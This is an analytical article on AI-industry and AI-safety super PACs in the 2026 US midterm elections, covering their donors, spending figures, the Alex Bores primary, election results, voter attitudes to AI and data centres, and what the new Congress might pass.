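Leading the Future began in August 2025. Its organisers modelled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had rewarded friendly candidates in both parties and punished unfriendly ones. Citation Needed's spending tracker, *Leading the Future*, shows that the network supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. Nearly all of the network's money came from three households. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them.

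Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Carson leads Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, and it too has a committee for each party: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. An allied nonprofit, Public First Action, said it had raised $80 million by June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million, on condition that none of it went towards influencing federal elections. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the Public First super PAC, according to Transformer's *Public First* (2026).

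Public First reveals less about its donors than the main committee of its rival, Leading the Future. By the end of September the nonprofit had passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. If it kept to the condition on Anthropic's gift, that money came from other donors, whose names it doesn't have to publish. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised this secrecy before the election. Leading the Future also has a secretive nonprofit, Build American AI, so voters couldn't see where all the money came from on either side.

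The two networks disagree less than their fight suggests. Both told CNBC that they want some guardrails. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future wants a consistent national framework. Carson defends state laws but thinks it would be natural for a comprehensive federal law to preempt them. Much of the argument is about how strict a federal law must be before it overrides state laws.

Their advertisements didn't always mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an American Mission commercial that called a Republican candidate a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China," but never referred to AI directly. The committee spent about $372,000 showing it. A candidate's win after such an advertisement is weak evidence that voters endorse light regulation.

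### The Bores race in New York

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a Democrat in New York's state assembly. He sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 he ran for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary would almost certainly decide the winner.

Bores lost the primary on 23 June, after the network spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, uses federal records and puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. By his figures, the race accounted for 42% of the two networks' primary spending.

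The result can't show that people in Manhattan rejected AI regulation, even though it looks like a victory for the industry. At most, it shows that they rejected one of the regulation's authors. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. He also supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), so voters who wanted weaker AI rules had little reason to prefer him.

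Leading the Future supported the final law after Hochul got legislators to weaken the bill's reporting duties and penalties, but it continued to oppose Bores because he had wanted the stronger version.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI rules, argues that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. But Public First's $15 million could also explain his rise. A candidate with almost twice as much spent for him as against him should gain support even if nobody resents the attacks.

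Leading the Future may have benefited from attacking Bores whether or not he lost, because some politicians would decide not to sponsor a safety bill if they thought it would bring $8 million of attacks. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project thought the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Some politicians weren't deterred. Fiefia, who had faced White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI money and won his race for the Utah senate on the same day as Bores's election.

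Leading the Future also lost some support because of the race. Brockman withdrew a second $25 million after OpenAI employees protested the campaign against Bores, according to NDTV Profit. In October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

### How much did they spend?

The figures in news reports are often larger than those in official filings. Super PACs must report independent expenditures, which are payments for messages that openly support or oppose a candidate. They also pay for staff and research, and the allied nonprofits can run advertisements about AI that don't tell anyone how to vote.

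| | Figure from the group or the press | Figure from federal filings |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, money raised | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $50.3 million in 2025; $80.8 million over the whole election cycle |
| Leading the Future, money spent | At least $54 million | $37.3 million in independent expenditures |
| Public First, money spent | More than $63 million | $26.4 million in independent expenditures |

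The Federal Election Commission filing for 2025 (FEC, 2026) covers only Leading the Future's main committee, but its $50.3 million is still far below the $125 million the network claimed. Some of the difference was probably money pledged but not yet paid, since Andreessen and Horowitz paid half of their $50 million in February 2026. Some may also have gone to Build American AI.

The $54 million figure is easier to believe. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network had just over $20 million left after the election. If it raised $80.8 million, it must have spent around $60 million. That includes more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, which federal election filings wouldn't list as spending on a congressional candidate.

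The $63 million figure for Public First's spending comes from the group itself, and the filings account for less than half of it. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) shows $18.5 million of independent expenditures by 1 December, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) shows $7.9 million. The third committee reported none. The three committees had raised no more than $34 million in total by the end of September, so if the group did spend $63 million, much of it probably went through the nonprofit.

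Federal records show that the two networks spent about $64 million on direct campaigning through independent expenditures. Sledge counted $50.7 million of spending in the primaries, which leaves roughly $13 million for the general election. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million of that.

### The November results

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported were elected. Leading the Future supported 48, of whom 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count. Two of the network's races still had no declared winner, including Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith's Senate race in Mississippi.

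That makes 59% for Public First and between 85% and 90% for Leading the Future, but the percentages say very little about influence. A network can get a high score by supporting people who were going to win anyway. To measure what its money did, one would need each candidate's chance of winning without the money, *p*ᵢ, and then calculate

extra wins = actual wins − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ).

Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, so 41 to 43 wins doesn't show that it changed anything. If, hypothetically, 40 of its candidates each had a 98% chance of winning and the other eight each had a 50% chance, about 43 would be expected to win without its help.

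Most of the candidates the network backed in contested races lost. Of those, it spent the most on South Carolina's Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to Democrat Annie Andrews in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline." Reports of the spending on Graham range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million. The highest figure, from Citation Needed, combines spending by two committees. One of them, Building the Future, spent $2.5 million on her, according to Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026). The network also spent more than $500,000 each on Republicans who lost House races in North Carolina and Montana.

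These candidates were all Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. Stan cites Fortune's count of the closest races, in which most Republicans supported by either AI network lost. If voters had been choosing between light and strict AI rules, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's. There is no sign of this in Fortune's count, although it covers few races.

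Public First can point to some winners. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of the Colorado law that the state replaced in May, are both going to Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign. This shows that a candidate can run on AI regulation and win, though both men are Democrats.

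Some of the winning candidates backed by Leading the Future may disappoint it. Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, endorsed state AI regulation after the network had spent more than $2 million on him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails to make sure AI develops "carefully and transparently."

### Did AI change anyone's vote?

AI seems to have mattered to voters, according to exit polls. In NBC's poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Lau and colleagues describe the same finding as covering both AI and data centres, which makes it harder to know what voters had in mind.

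Questions like this are poor at measuring salience, because a voter who calls one issue a major factor can say the same about prices, crime, abortion and the president. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher among voters' concerns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

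When the Democratic pollster David Shor asked in the autumn how important people considered 39 subjects, AI ranked 22nd, about level with crime, according to Zvi. AI had gained as much importance in a single week, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, as in the whole previous year. So concern was rising fast from a low level and may have risen further by election day.

An issue can rank low and still decide a close race. Suppose a tenth of the 23% who called data centres crucial switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of data centres. That 2.3% of voters would move the margin by 4.6 points, since each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. We can't tell from the exit polls whether the share who switched was a tenth or close to zero, because many of those voters would have chosen the Democrat anyway.

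CBS News has evidence that holding a popular opinion often didn't change how people voted. Most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but most of them still voted Republican for other reasons.

### Data centres and everything else

Opposing a data centre is also different from wanting independent tests of frontier models. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which 65% of 1,000 adults opposed data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers.

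The survey's researchers think the data centre issue helped the Democrats. People who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate over the Republican by 48% to 25%, and opposition was still linked to voting intention after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. The adjusted result is better evidence than a simple comparison, but Trump had loudly supported data centres, so people who disliked him may have turned against data centres for that reason. Adjusting for party only partly removes this problem.

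Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres and similar projects, in places as different as California and North Dakota. These are the clearest results of the election because people voted on the issue itself rather than for a candidate with a party label. They show deep opposition to data centres, but the reasons for it may vary. Brookings calls data centres "a convenient proxy for major debates regarding the future," including those about inequality and the power of billionaires, so a vote against one could express many different grievances with the technology industry.

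Candidates mostly campaigned on data centres too. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that by early September campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning them, with both parties taking the popular side against them. Gina Hinojosa used the issue to help defeat Texas governor Greg Abbott, even though Abbott had announced that the state would stop issuing permits. Either voters didn't trust his change of mind or they were angry about something else. In a Utah primary in June, by contrast, Republican congressman Blake Moore declined to oppose a controversial data centre and beat a challenger who had made it a central issue.

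A national swing makes all these races hard to interpret. Researchers could compare how far voters moved towards the Democrats in places where candidates fought over AI and in similar places where they didn't:

effect of the issue ≈ swing where AI was prominent − swing elsewhere.

If Democrats gained nine points in the first group and seven in the second (invented figures), AI could explain about two points, and probably less, because campaigns talk about an issue where they expect it to work. Until someone makes a comparison of this kind, it is plausible that AI won the election for the Democrats, but safer to say that it helped them a little.

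### What the new Congress can pass

Politicians may act on the election results whether or not AI caused them. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will fear voters more than the industry's money. Republicans and Democrats in the House have started an AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members.

Passing a federal safety law would still take Republican votes. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats will have 56 of 100 senators and at least 259 of 435 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so the law would need at least four Republican senators. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and, on the December count, up to 31 Republican representatives would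 have to join them.

Leading the Future can therefore lose many of its contested races and still get part of what it wants, because blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one. But a deadlocked Congress can't preempt state AI laws either. Democrats will hold 30 of the 50 governorships. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce the transparency bill he withdrew in 2026.
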